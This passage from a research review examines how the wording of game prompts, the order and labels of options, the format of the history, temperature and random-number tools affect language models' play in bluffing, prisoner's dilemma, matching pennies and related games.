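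| Formal | 67.4% | 58.9% |
| Payoffs only | 65.0% | 57.7% |

GPT-4o-mini's jump of nearly 60 points is far too large to be noise. In a separate test, again with ten games each, Claude's bluff rate ranged from 49.5 to 64.5 per cent across four temperatures. Pechon-Elkins and Chun considered that variation consistent with chance.

The cause of the jump is less clear. Only the narrative version used the word "bluff" and included a worked example of bluffing. The other two updated the displayed range of legal claims each round to run from the player's own number up to 6, which draws attention to the option of claiming a higher number. The narrative version always showed the range as 1 to 6 and explained the lower limit in words. GPT-4o-mini may have reacted to the removal of a loaded word, the more visible range or the loss of the story. Separating these effects would require versions that change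 one feature at a time.

With the new wording, GPT-4o-mini's rates came close to a rate from game theory, but the model did not become an expert player. Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed an equilibrium in which a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, so the bluff rate for low numbers is two thirds. One third of the higher claims are then bluffs, so a challenge gains nothing on average (4 × ⅓ − 2 × ⅔ = 0). But a player who bluffed two thirds of the time with each low number would have the same overall rate. In the main experiment, which used the narrative prompt, Pechon-Elkins and Chun rejected the equilibrium's pattern for every model they could test.

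The first release of this paper, in March 2026, reported the opposite effect. It gave a bluff rate of exactly zero for both models under the formal and payoffs-only versions, but the models had bluffed in more than half of those moves. The analysis program read moves from a field that held the history of each round. The logs for these two versions lacked that field, so the program returned zero instead of marking the result as missing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the mistake when they recalculated the rates from the raw records. When a framing effect has exactly the same extreme value in every new condition, that is a good reason to check the transcripts.

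### Stories and numbers

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets its games in 1,535 high-stakes stories, whereas many games in research papers consist of little more than a payoff table. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either commit to limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster deployment. Across the 490 prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent, and the average for all 15 models was 47 per cent.

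The stories describe the outcomes in words, and the models played more selfishly when Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which each player can hold firm or give way and both do worst if neither gives way. Averaged over 14 models, choices that maximised the players' combined payoff became 10.6 percentage points less common, and equilibrium play became 7.7 points more common. The drop in choices that maximised the combined payoff was between 15 and 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

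Run-to-run noise is much smaller than this. Cobben and colleagues repeated 278 scenarios five times with 13 models, and the overall share of choices that maximised the combined payoff had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

Removing the story had a larger effect. Given only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected 91 per cent of the time on average. But this change isn't equivalent in the sense used here. A story about autonomous weapons involves people who might die but aren't players in the game, and a model that cooperates for their sake loses that reason when the story is removed. Adding numerical payoffs to the story comes closer to an equivalent change, because the story already makes clear which outcomes each player prefers. However, the numbers also tell the model how large the differences are, and they may shift its attention. In reasoning written by four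 of the models, talk of maximising payoffs was more common before choices that led to a worse joint outcome.

The order of the options mattered when two players needed to pick the same one. With payoffs shown and the options in a fixed order, the models coordinated 85 per cent of the time. Shuffling the order lowered this rate by 10.5 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that always chose the first-listed option would match its copy every time in the fixed order, but only half the time if each player saw a random order.

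Cobben and colleagues also appended text that changed the rules, such as a binding contract or a mediator who privately recommends a move to each player. The mediator raised the share of choices that maximised the combined payoff by 31 percentage points. Contracts made outcomes worse in Chicken, because a model often held firm when the prompt told it that the other player would give way. The share of games in which both players held firm rose from 6 to 38 per cent. The added rules create a new game, so it is appropriate for a model to react to them. The effects are still useful for comparison, because GPT-5.2's reaction to bullet points was larger than either effect.

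### The language of the prompt

A good translation should leave a game unchanged. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presents software that runs the same game in several languages. The study used English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, and native speakers edited the machine translations of the prompts. The software can also give each player a cooperative or selfish personality.

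*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used this software to compare play in English and Vietnamese in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all old models now, with 40 games in each setting. Models that did better in English tended to do worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa. Pairs of GPT-4o or Mistral players with cooperative personalities mostly defected in Vietnamese.

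Part of this effect may come from models misunderstanding the payoffs. Huynh and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1 or 10, which doesn't change the best move. With the small payoffs and a Vietnamese prompt, Claude seemed to seek high penalties instead of low ones, and they suspect that it misread the numbers. Their paper is also unclear about whether the payoffs are rewards or penalties. It orders them as if they were rewards but reports the results as penalties, and its labels for cooperation and defection fit only penalties.

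They also ran a public goods game with three players. In each of ten rounds, a player either keeps 10 units or contributes them to a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divides equally. Even at 2.9, a player gets back only 9.67 units from contributing 10, so each player always does better by keeping them, although everyone gains if all three contribute. Contributions tended to start higher in English and decline gradually, while in Vietnamese they often dropped steeply in the first few rounds.

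The effect of language depended on the personality. With a selfish personality, GPT-4o never contributed in either language, and the other two models contributed about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. With a cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed far more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral contributed equally often in both. Language did affect Mistral in the prisoner's dilemma, where it defected in Vietnamese, so a single model's sensitivity to language can vary from game to game.

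The translated prompts led to different play, but these results don't show that the language itself caused the difference. Each language had only one translation, so an effect of Vietnamese can't be separated from an effect of the particular Vietnamese wording. Even within English, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate changed by nearly 60 points between two descriptions. Testing several independent translations of each prompt would show whether play differs more between languages than between wordings in the same language. The samples in the public goods game were also small, with six runs for GPT-4o, eight for Claude and ten for Mistral.

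### The record of play

Ye and colleagues presented the record of earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's rate of cooperation. The statistics add no information, but they spare the model from calculating them from the record. When two copies of a model played each other, the form of the record had a significant effect only on GPT-5.2. Its largest difference was a 6.2-point fall in cooperation when sentences replaced the table. Gemini's largest difference was 13.8 points, but this was not significant because its results varied so much between games.

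A persona can affect play from the first round, but the form of the record can't, because there is nothing to report yet. If two copies cooperate nearly all the time, their rounds are almost identical and the record is easy to read in any form. Claude's results suggest that the form matters more when the record is varied. Adding statistics to the sentences shifted its cooperation by an average of 11.4 points against the four programs, but by only 2.3 points against a copy. In all six comparisons between forms, changing the form had a smaller effect on Claude when it played itself. Experiments with two cooperative copies may therefore underestimate how much the presentation of the record matters.

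### The request for a move

Akata, Schulz and colleagues varied how they asked for a move in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. They mainly tested GPT-4, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, and taking turns is a fair solution. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner who alternated. It coordinated better, including with human players, when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The payoffs and the record of earlier moves were the same, so GPT-4 must already have had the information it needed and failed to use it. Current models that reason before they answer may make such a prediction unprompted, in which case the extra request would probably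 help them less.

The same researchers found that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected in every round after a single defection by the other player, even if that player went back to cooperating. It became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Against a program that keeps cooperating whatever happens, permanent defection earns the most points, so this behaviour lowers GPT-4's score only against players who respond to it.

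The newer experiments mostly don't test how the move request affects play. Ye and colleagues ended every prompt with the same instruction, which asked for the action first and a short reason second. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also put the reasoning last, while Zheng and colleagues asked for the reason first. A written reason can influence the move only if it comes before it. Researchers could measure this effect by giving a model the same record many times and changing only whether it must write the move or the reason first.

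The request must also allow the model enough tokens to reply. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each response to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and Kimi K2 often used them all before writing an answer. It returned empty replies in 99.5 per cent of its turns in the bluffing game and 78 per cent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The program silently replaced these with a fixed claim of 1 in the bluffing game and a defection in the prisoner's dilemma. As a result, the first release reported that Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically, a finding that Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since withdrawn.

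Ye and colleagues' program likewise recorded a defection if it could not read a reply after one retry. Unreadable replies are unlikely to explain a 75-point fall in GPT-5.2's cooperation, because the required format was short and the same for every persona. But any unreadable replies would also have lowered the measured cooperation rate.

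## Preferred positions, letters and moves

A game prompt has to name the moves and list them in some order. The names and the order can change a model's answer even though they don't change the payoffs. The models that Cobben and colleagues tested, for example, coordinated less well when the order of the options varied. Suppose J is listed first and a model picks it in 80 per cent of runs. The model may favour the letter J, the first position or the move that J stands for. A single prompt can't separate these explanations, because J has the same position and meaning in every run.

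### Crossing labels with listing orders

Counterbalancing solves this problem by pairing each move with every letter and every position equally often. Foster did this in the lopsided game of matching pennies, in which a multiplier k raises Row's prize for Top. With two moves and the letters J and F, there are four arrangements. The table shows how often the open model Qwen3.8 27B chose Top as Row when k was 4 and the base prize was $100. The model answered 40 times per arrangement, each time with a single letter and no written reasoning.

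| | Top comes first | Top comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| J stands for Top | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| F stands for Top | 77.5% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 61% | 71% | 66% |

Top had each letter and each position half the time, so the overall average of 66 per cent measures the preference for Top itself. The right-hand column isolates the effect of the letter, and the bottom row isolates the effect of position. Qwen chose Top 32.5 points more often as F than as J. It chose Top 10 points less often when Top came first, but with 80 replies for each position, chance alone could produce a difference of about 15 points.

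Such averages can hide effects that depend on each other. Another open model, Gemma 4 31B, played Column with k at 8. When J stood for Left, the model chose Left in 75 per cent of replies if Left came first and 12.5 per cent if it came second. When W stood for Left, the effect reversed, to 37.5 and 97.5 per cent. Averaged over the two letters, the model chose Left in 56 per cent of replies when it came first and 55 per cent when it came second, although changing the order shifted the share by about 60 points with each letter.

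A chi-square test can detect this kind of pattern, because it checks whether a single probability could explain the results under every arrangement. Foster used three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z) in four arrangements each, which makes 12 variants. Let n be the number of replies per variant, xᵥ the number that choose a given move under variant v, and p̂ the share that choose it over all variants. The test statistic is

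χ² = Σᵥ (xᵥ − n p̂)² / (n p̂ (1 − p̂))

If all 12 variants share one probability, χ² averages about 11 and exceeds 19.7 only 5 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, played Column with k at 2 and gave ten replies per variant. It chose Left 7, 2, 8, 6, 6, 6, 7, 4, 6, 5, 4 and 5 times. A constant probability of 55 per cent could easily have produced counts this uneven, since χ² is only 11.7. In the same game, Gemma played Row with reasoning on and chose Top in all 40 replies under six variants and in none under the other six. χ² is then 480, the highest possible value for 480 replies.

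Passing the test is weak evidence of stability when each variant has only ten replies. With k at 4, Gemini's play as Row passed easily, yet it chose Top in 73 per cent of replies when Top came first and 50 per cent when Top came second. Chance would produce a gap that large between two groups of 60 replies only about 1 per cent of the time. This comparison was picked from many after the fact, so it is only a hint. But a researcher who suspects a position effect should plan to compare positions directly, because the test across all 12 variants is less sensitive to any one pattern.

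### Letters and places in practice

Foster tested three open models with and without reasoning, and three commercial models with reasoning only. Each model played both roles with k at 2, 4 and 8 and with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, none of which were paid out. The prompt described a one-time decision against "another participant". The next table gives the share of replies that chose the first-listed move or a particular letter. The figures for the commercial models come from the $100 games only. A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent in every column.

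| Model | First-listed move | J over F | K over Q | W over Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 59% | 36% | 65% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 78% | 54% | 38% | 55% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, no reasoning | 50% | 50% | 56% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | 61% | 48% | 50% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 66% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, reasoning | 82% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
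| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 67% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning | 61% | 49% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning | 61% | 48% | 48% | 52% |

Without reasoning, the three open models had different biases. Gemma favoured the first position. Nemotron had no overall preference for a position but chose the letter Z about three times as often as W, a bias that an experiment that only reversed the list would not have detected. For k at 4 and 8, the chi-square test rejected the hypothesis of a common probability in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, role, base prize and k.

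Reasoning removed almost all of the preference for particular letters, but it didn't remove the preference for the move listed first, and in Nemotron it created that preference. A model that works through the payoffs has little reason to choose by letter, but it may still consider the moves in the order listed and choose the first when the calculation doesn't favour either.

The size of the payoffs could also sway a model's choices arbitrarily, as a label can. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the equilibrium unchanged, and on average it hardly changed the models' play. But when Gemma played Column without reasoning and with k at 8, it chose Left in 21 per cent of replies at $10, 40 per cent at $100 and 25 per cent at $1,000. If Gemma were responding to the higher stakes, its share of Left choices would be unlikely to rise and then fall.

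Moves are often named A and B, but language models can favour one of these letters over the other. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied open models in repeated two-move games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the language model's hidden states, then worked out the best move against that estimate. When the best move was A, the language model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best move was B, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. The payoffs were random, so neither letter had an advantage across the 1,000 games.

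The original prompts always listed A first, so a bias toward the first option would also have raised A's probability. When Sobotka and colleagues listed B first, the model still gave A the extra probability. Shuffling the list would therefore not have removed this bias, and an experimenter would also need to swap which move each letter stands for. Stating the estimate of the opponent's strategy in the prompt reduced the gap in probability between the letters, perhaps because it gave the model a clearer reason to prefer one move.

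### Order effects in a test of social preferences

A preference for a position can also look like a moral attitude. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models a standard test of how much people care about others' earnings. Each of its six questions offers nine ways to divide points between oneself and another person. The score is an angle computed from the average number of points that go to each:

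score = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

A score between about 22 and 57 degrees counts as cooperative, and one between −12 and 22 as individualistic. Reversing the order of the nine options, without changing their content, lowered the average score across the eight models. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower, while GPT-5.4 scored higher. The models answered without reasoning, and Saponara and colleagues calculated the scores from the probabilities of the first token.

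A bias toward one end of the list could by itself shift scores in either direction. If the standard order is the one used in the paper's prompts, a model that always picks option 1 gives itself 78.3 points on average and the other person 66.7, for a score of 30 degrees, which counts as cooperative. With every list reversed, the same model gives averages of 81.7 and 58.3 and scores 15 degrees, which counts as individualistic. A model that always picks the last option would move from 15 to 30 degrees. Real models surely have weaker biases, but even a partial one would move the score.

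The experiment doesn't distinguish a preference for a place in the list from a preference for a label. The options in the prompt are numbered from 1 to 9, and the model has to answer with a number, so reversing the list presumably also changed which number went with which division. A model that tends to choose the digit 1 would therefore give the same answers as one that tends to choose the first option. Separating the two would require another version in which the numbers run from 9 down to 1.

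### An even split without any mixing

Counterbalancing removes a bias from the average, which can make a biased model appear to choose at random. When k is 2 in matching pennies, exchanging the names of both players' moves produces the same game. Half of the 12 variants are therefore word-for-word copies of the other half with Top and Bottom exchanged. Whatever its habits, any model will choose Top in about half of its replies overall, which is also the equilibrium probability.

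The reasoning models played this game with almost no variation. As Row, Gemma chose the first-listed move in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432. The three commercial models each chose it in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. When Foster compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, the moves matched in 94 to 100 per cent of pairs for each model. Players who chose between the two moves with equal probability would match in about 50 per cent.

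The preference for the first position was generally weaker when the models played Column. In the $100 games it ranged from 58 per cent for Gemini, which is consistent with chance, to 100 per cent for Nemotron. One possible reason is that Row does better when the moves match and Column does better when they differ, and the prompts list corresponding moves in the same order. A Row player who expects both sides to notice the first option should therefore pick it, while a Column player with the same expectation should pick the second.

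Pooling the variants can also hide answers that don't depend on the game. As Column, Nemotron chose the first-listed move in 95.5 per cent of its replies. Because Left was listed first half the time, its pooled share of Left at k = 4 and k = 8 was 47 per cent, which could be mistaken for nearly even mixing. Publishing the share for each variant beside the pooled share would expose both problems.

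### The pull of the player's own prize

When k was above 2, payoffs mostly influenced reasoning models' choices more than labels did. The table compares their choices with equilibrium play, as a percentage of replies.

| Model, with reasoning | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
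| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

When playing as Row, every model chose Top more often as its own prize grew, much as Goeree and Holt's human players did. Foster measured this effect by regressing the choice of Top on the logarithm of k, with a separate baseline for each variant. The equilibrium slope is 0, and the six models' slopes ranged from 0.33 to 0.36. A slope of 0.35 means that Top becomes about 49 percentage points more common as k goes from 2 to 8 (0.35 × ln 4 = 0.49). Without reasoning, only Gemma responded clearly to the prize.

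Choosing Top makes sense if Row expects Column to choose Left with a probability above 1/k. But Gemini's predictions in the two roles contradicted each other. In all eight of the Row replies choosing Top that Foster read closely, Gemini predicted that Column would choose Left often enough to justify Top. In all ten Column replies, it predicted that Row would try for the big prize, and it chose Right. If two copies of Gemini played each other with k at 8, they would almost always choose Top and Right. Row would then earn one base prize, whereas Bottom would have earned it two.

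Foster read 68 replies from the games with k at 4 and 8. All 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 from Haiku, which was playing Column, calculated equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single move. A few of Haiku's calculations were wrong or incomplete. Some replies for Column chose Right because it has the larger probability in equilibrium. Others treated the moves as equally good and chose Left because it gave the two players a higher combined payoff. One Gemma reply described its equilibrium play as flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

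These reasons cast doubt on the Column results that look close to equilibrium. At a k of 8, Haiku and Gemma chose Left about as often as they would in equilibrium, but their shares hardly changed between 4 and 8, while the equilibrium share halves. Their answers varied because they used different arguments in different runs, and the resulting frequency happened to be close to the equilibrium share.

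Gemini's play may also reflect knowledge of the original experiment. With the $100 prize and k at 4, its reasoning summaries mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42 per cent of Row replies. A model that recognises the experiment may be recalling how people played it, so its resemblance to human players is weaker evidence that it decides as they do.

No single reply of this kind is a mistake in a one-shot game, because both moves earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. But an opponent who can learn the model's habits, for instance by querying the same model beforehand, can exploit them. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn 2 base prizes instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5. When k is 8, Row's average falls from 1.875 to 1.

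To estimate this weakness across all the games, Foster used a random half of each prompt's replies to find the opponent's best move and the other half to calculate how much that move would earn. Against the reasoning models, the opponent earned between 16 per cent (Gemini) and 56 per cent (Nemotron) more than in equilibrium. These figures assume that the opponent knows which version of the prompt the model received. An opponent who knows only the game would probably earn less.

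### Following stated probabilities

A model may fail to mix its choices because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't act on the right ones. To test only whether a model can act on given probabilities, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent, and the same 12 arrangements of letters and places.

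With reasoning, the models almost always gave the more likely letter. Across the eight unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 replies and Luna in 954. Qwen and Gemma did so in all 3,840, and Nemotron in all but 46. So when a prompt asked for a letter one third of the time, the model almost never gave it. Foster cites Jang, Lee and Kim's *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) among earlier work with the same result.

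The observed percentages differed from the requested ones by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 points. A player who always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would have an average error of 15.4 points. The models' errors are nearly what a rule without any randomness would produce, plus some bias in the 50–50 case. In that case, Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84 per cent of the time. Gemini chose it 51 per cent of the time overall, close to the requested 50, but 35 per cent when it was listed first and 67 per cent when it was listed second.

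The models' reasoning may help explain what went wrong. Foster searched it for key phrases and found that 88 per cent of Nemotron's replies and 68 per cent of Qwen's contained a statement that the model cannot produce a random outcome. Phrases describing the result of an imaginary draw appeared in 82 per cent of Nemotron's replies and 65 per cent of Gemma's. These counts may include phrases used in passing. But since the final answer was almost always the likelier letter, any imaginary draws must nearly always have produced that letter.

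Omitting the reasoning helped only Qwen, reducing its average error from 18.4 points to 9.1. Gemma again always gave the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. Nemotron tended to repeat whichever letter the instruction named, and chose it 56 per cent of the time even when the instruction gave it a probability of 1 per cent.

### Why raising the temperature doesn't help much

A higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it can't aim them at a particular probability. If a model answers with one token and all others are negligible, the odds between two letters at temperature T are

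odds at T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose a prompt asks a model to choose one of two letters 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and the model gives that letter a probability of 99 per cent in both cases. The temperature would have to be about 4.2 to produce 75 per cent and about 2.1 to produce 90 per cent, so no single setting works for both. Raising the temperature also moves every probability towards a half, so it can't correct a model that favours the wrong letter.

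Foster's results fit this account. The open models answered without reasoning at temperatures from 0.25 to as high as 1.5. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen's average error on the stated probabilities from 17.6 to 9.1 points, and raising it to 1.25 did not reduce the error further. Gemma's error changed by less than a point. In matching pennies with k at 8, the share of rounds in which Gemma chose Left rose from 28 to 32 per cent, further from the equilibrium of 12.5 per cent.

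Very high temperatures also produce more invalid replies. At a temperature of 2, only 80 per cent of Gemma's replies to the stated-probability prompts were valid, and at 1.5, 85 per cent of Qwen's were. Foster excluded any temperature at which fewer than 95 per cent of replies were valid.

### Base models and aligned models

Some of this rigidity seems to come from the later stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better, a process called alignment. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama-3.1 base models with four aligned versions of them, at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

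Researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick when asked for a random number, and Meta's own aligned version gave it most of the time. The base models favoured 7 only slightly, and their answers were much more evenly spread. Larger models spread their answers less evenly than smaller ones of the same type. Adjusting the temperature to make the answers equally varied did not remove the difference between base and aligned models.

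When the models had to write ten random numbers in one reply, the totals for each number became more even, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four aligned versions had more even totals than the base model. But the aligned models achieved this by avoiding repeats. Ten fair draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one list in 650 has none. Every aligned model produced lists with no repeats more often than any other kind, while the base models usually produced three repeats, like a true random source. As with counterbalancing, even totals did not mean that the individual choices were random.

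West and Potts also had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their move probabilities. In each round, the program countered the model's most likely move. In a hide-and-seek game, it searched the place where the model was most likely to hide, out of seven. The table gives the larger models' net scores (the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost).

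| Model, 70 billion parameters | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Aligned with example answers only (Tulu-SFT) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Full Tulu alignment | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's alignment (Llama-Instruct) | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The program wins whenever the model plays its most likely move, so the model's loss rate estimates the average probability of that move. The loss rate was 67 per cent for Meta's aligned version and 49 per cent for the base model. A perfect player would lose 33 per cent of the time, so even the base model was far from random.

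An even spread was the right answer in all these tasks, so a base model that barely understood the game would score well because its uncertainty would spread its probability widely. Unequal targets would test this explanation, because a model would have to understand the request to favour some options by the right amount. The comparison also covers only one family of models from 2024, so it doesn't show how much current alignment methods add to the problem.

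### Supplying the randomness

The most effective remedy in Foster's experiments was a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt described the tool as optional, and the model chose whether to request a number and how to use it. For example, a model told to choose J with probability 0.25 could choose J if the number was below 0.25. The next table gives average errors in percentage points without and with the tool. The last column shows how often the models used it in matching pennies when k was 4 or 8.

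| Model | Stated probabilities | Matching pennies | Used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 94% |

When the probabilities were stated, every model used the tool in at least 99 per cent of decisions, and the remaining errors are about what chance would produce. A perfect player would still average an error of about 2.5 points with the commercial models' sample size and 1.3 with the open models'. Once the models had a random number, they could evidently turn it into a choice.

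The game also required the models to identify a reason to randomise. Gemma used the tool in 98 per cent of its decisions when k was 2 and the moves looked equally good. When k was higher, it almost never used the tool and kept choosing Top. Gemini used the tool in every decision when k was 2, but in only 38 per cent when k was 8.

Models that used the tool did not always choose with the right probabilities either. With k at 4, Gemini called the tool for a number in 80 per cent of its decisions as Column. If it had used each number to choose Left a quarter of the time, those decisions alone would have made Left about 20 per cent of its choices. The actual share was 3.6 per cent, so Gemini must have given Left a much lower probability or did not use many of the numbers. With k at 8, Nemotron almost always called the tool but chose Left 31 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent at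 equilibrium.

Some of the improvement in the game may come from the prompt, since offering random numbers suggests that randomising is a good idea. A user who wants equilibrium play can state the probabilities as well as supply the tool. Stating the probabilities doesn't suit an experiment on what a model would choose, because it gives the model its strategy. Foster also tried showing the models their own earlier choices, but they then alternated or filled quotas instead of choosing independently.

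The prompt in *String Seed of Thought* needs no tool, because the model calculates its choice from a random string that it writes itself. In one method that models came up with themselves, they add up the characters' standard numeric codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, the string "k7R" has the codes 107, 55 and 82, which add up to 244. In rock-paper-scissors, dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for Paper.

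The characters needn't be perfectly random. Suppose there are M options, where M is a prime number, and the model picks each of n characters independently. Let dᵢ be the distance between the distribution of character i's remainder and an even one, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The distance between the final choice's distribution and an even one is then at most

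(√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

With three options and a distance of 0.3 for every character, the limit on the bias is 0.15 for three characters and 0.004 for ten. The limit shrinks quickly because each extra character multiplies it by 0.6. At distances of 0.5 or more, extra characters do not lower the limit. Real models choose each character partly based on earlier ones, and a separate result covers that case with a different calculation.

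The researchers tested five models on five sets of target probabilities. They scored the answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The string method lowered the score in 24 of the 25 comparisons, by 51 to 99 per cent. The exception was QwQ-32B on an even choice between two options, which it already handled well. With a plain request for an uneven choice between two options, GPT-4o scored 0.117 every time, which is the score a model gets if it always gives an answer that should come up 70 per cent of the time. The string method reduced GPT-4o's score to about 0.01.

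The method still depends on randomly sampling tokens, because with greedy decoding the model would write nearly the same string each time and so make the same choice. A random string also doesn't help a model decide which probabilities to use. In rock-paper-scissors with ordinary payoffs, an even split is easy to work out, and the researchers report that the method let a model compete evenly with programs that exploit patterns. But in the lopsided game, a model could write a perfectly random string and still use it to choose Top nearly every time.

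## Move patterns that depend on history

The totals for each move do not show whether earlier rounds influence a model's choices. A model that strictly alternates between J and F plays J half the time, and so does a model that picks one of them at random each round, but only the alternating model's next move is easy to predict.

Let h stand for the record of earlier moves and outcomes. A model's play depends on history if, under the same instructions,

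P(next move = a | h) ≠ P(next move = a | h′)

for some move a and some pair of records h and h′. Researchers can't compare every pair, because ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors have about 3.5 billion possible records. They group records by a feature such as the last result, which gives a few common patterns:

| Pattern | Effect on the next move |
|---|---|
| Repeating | The last move is more likely than its overall frequency suggests |
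| Alternating | The last move is less likely than its overall frequency suggests |
| Filling a quota | A move becomes less likely the more often the player has used it |
| Win-stay, lose-switch | The player tends to repeat winning moves and change losing ones |
| Retaliating | Defection is more likely after the other player defects |

### Telling strategy from layout

A model receives the history of a game as text, so changing the layout of that text can change the model's moves even when the history is the same. A researcher might then mistake an effect of the layout for a change of strategy.

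Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, gave models the record of a rock-paper-scissors game and asked which of 19 listed strategies each player was using. Some players chose with fixed probabilities, and others followed a rule such as copying the opponent's last move. When the researchers put a 100-round record into a table, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 58 to 29 per cent on rule-followers but rose from 72 to 98 per cent on fixed-probability players. The table seems to have made the model more likely to treat any player as random. With 1,000-round records, GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, improving from 42 to 56 per cent on rule-followers and falling from 66 to 54 per cent on fixed-probability players.

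One control runs the same sequence of requests without the record. Any preference that remains, such as one for a particular letter, can't come from the history. But the control removes both the record's content and its layout, so it can't separate their effects.

A shuffled record keeps the layout, the number of rounds and the totals, but puts the rounds in random order. Both players' moves in a round have to stay together, and the experimenter has to recalculate any running score. Suppose a model plays Rock in 70 per cent of runs after a record that ends with its Rock beating Scissors. If it still plays Rock 70 per cent of the time after a shuffled version that ends with its Paper losing to Scissors, it was not repeating Rock because Rock had just won. It may be responding to the totals, which shuffling preserves, or to the layout. To test whether it is responding to the layout, the experimenter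 can show both records in a second layout. If switching records changes the model's play by a similar amount in each layout, the model is responding to the content.

Experimenters can also ask the model about the record of the game. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) asked three older models questions such as which action a player took in round 5. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the prompt left out the cumulative scores, so Llama 2 had to add up the points itself, and it did much worse on questions about totals. A model that gets such questions wrong may be following a sensible strategy but misreading the record.

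### Ten choices in a row

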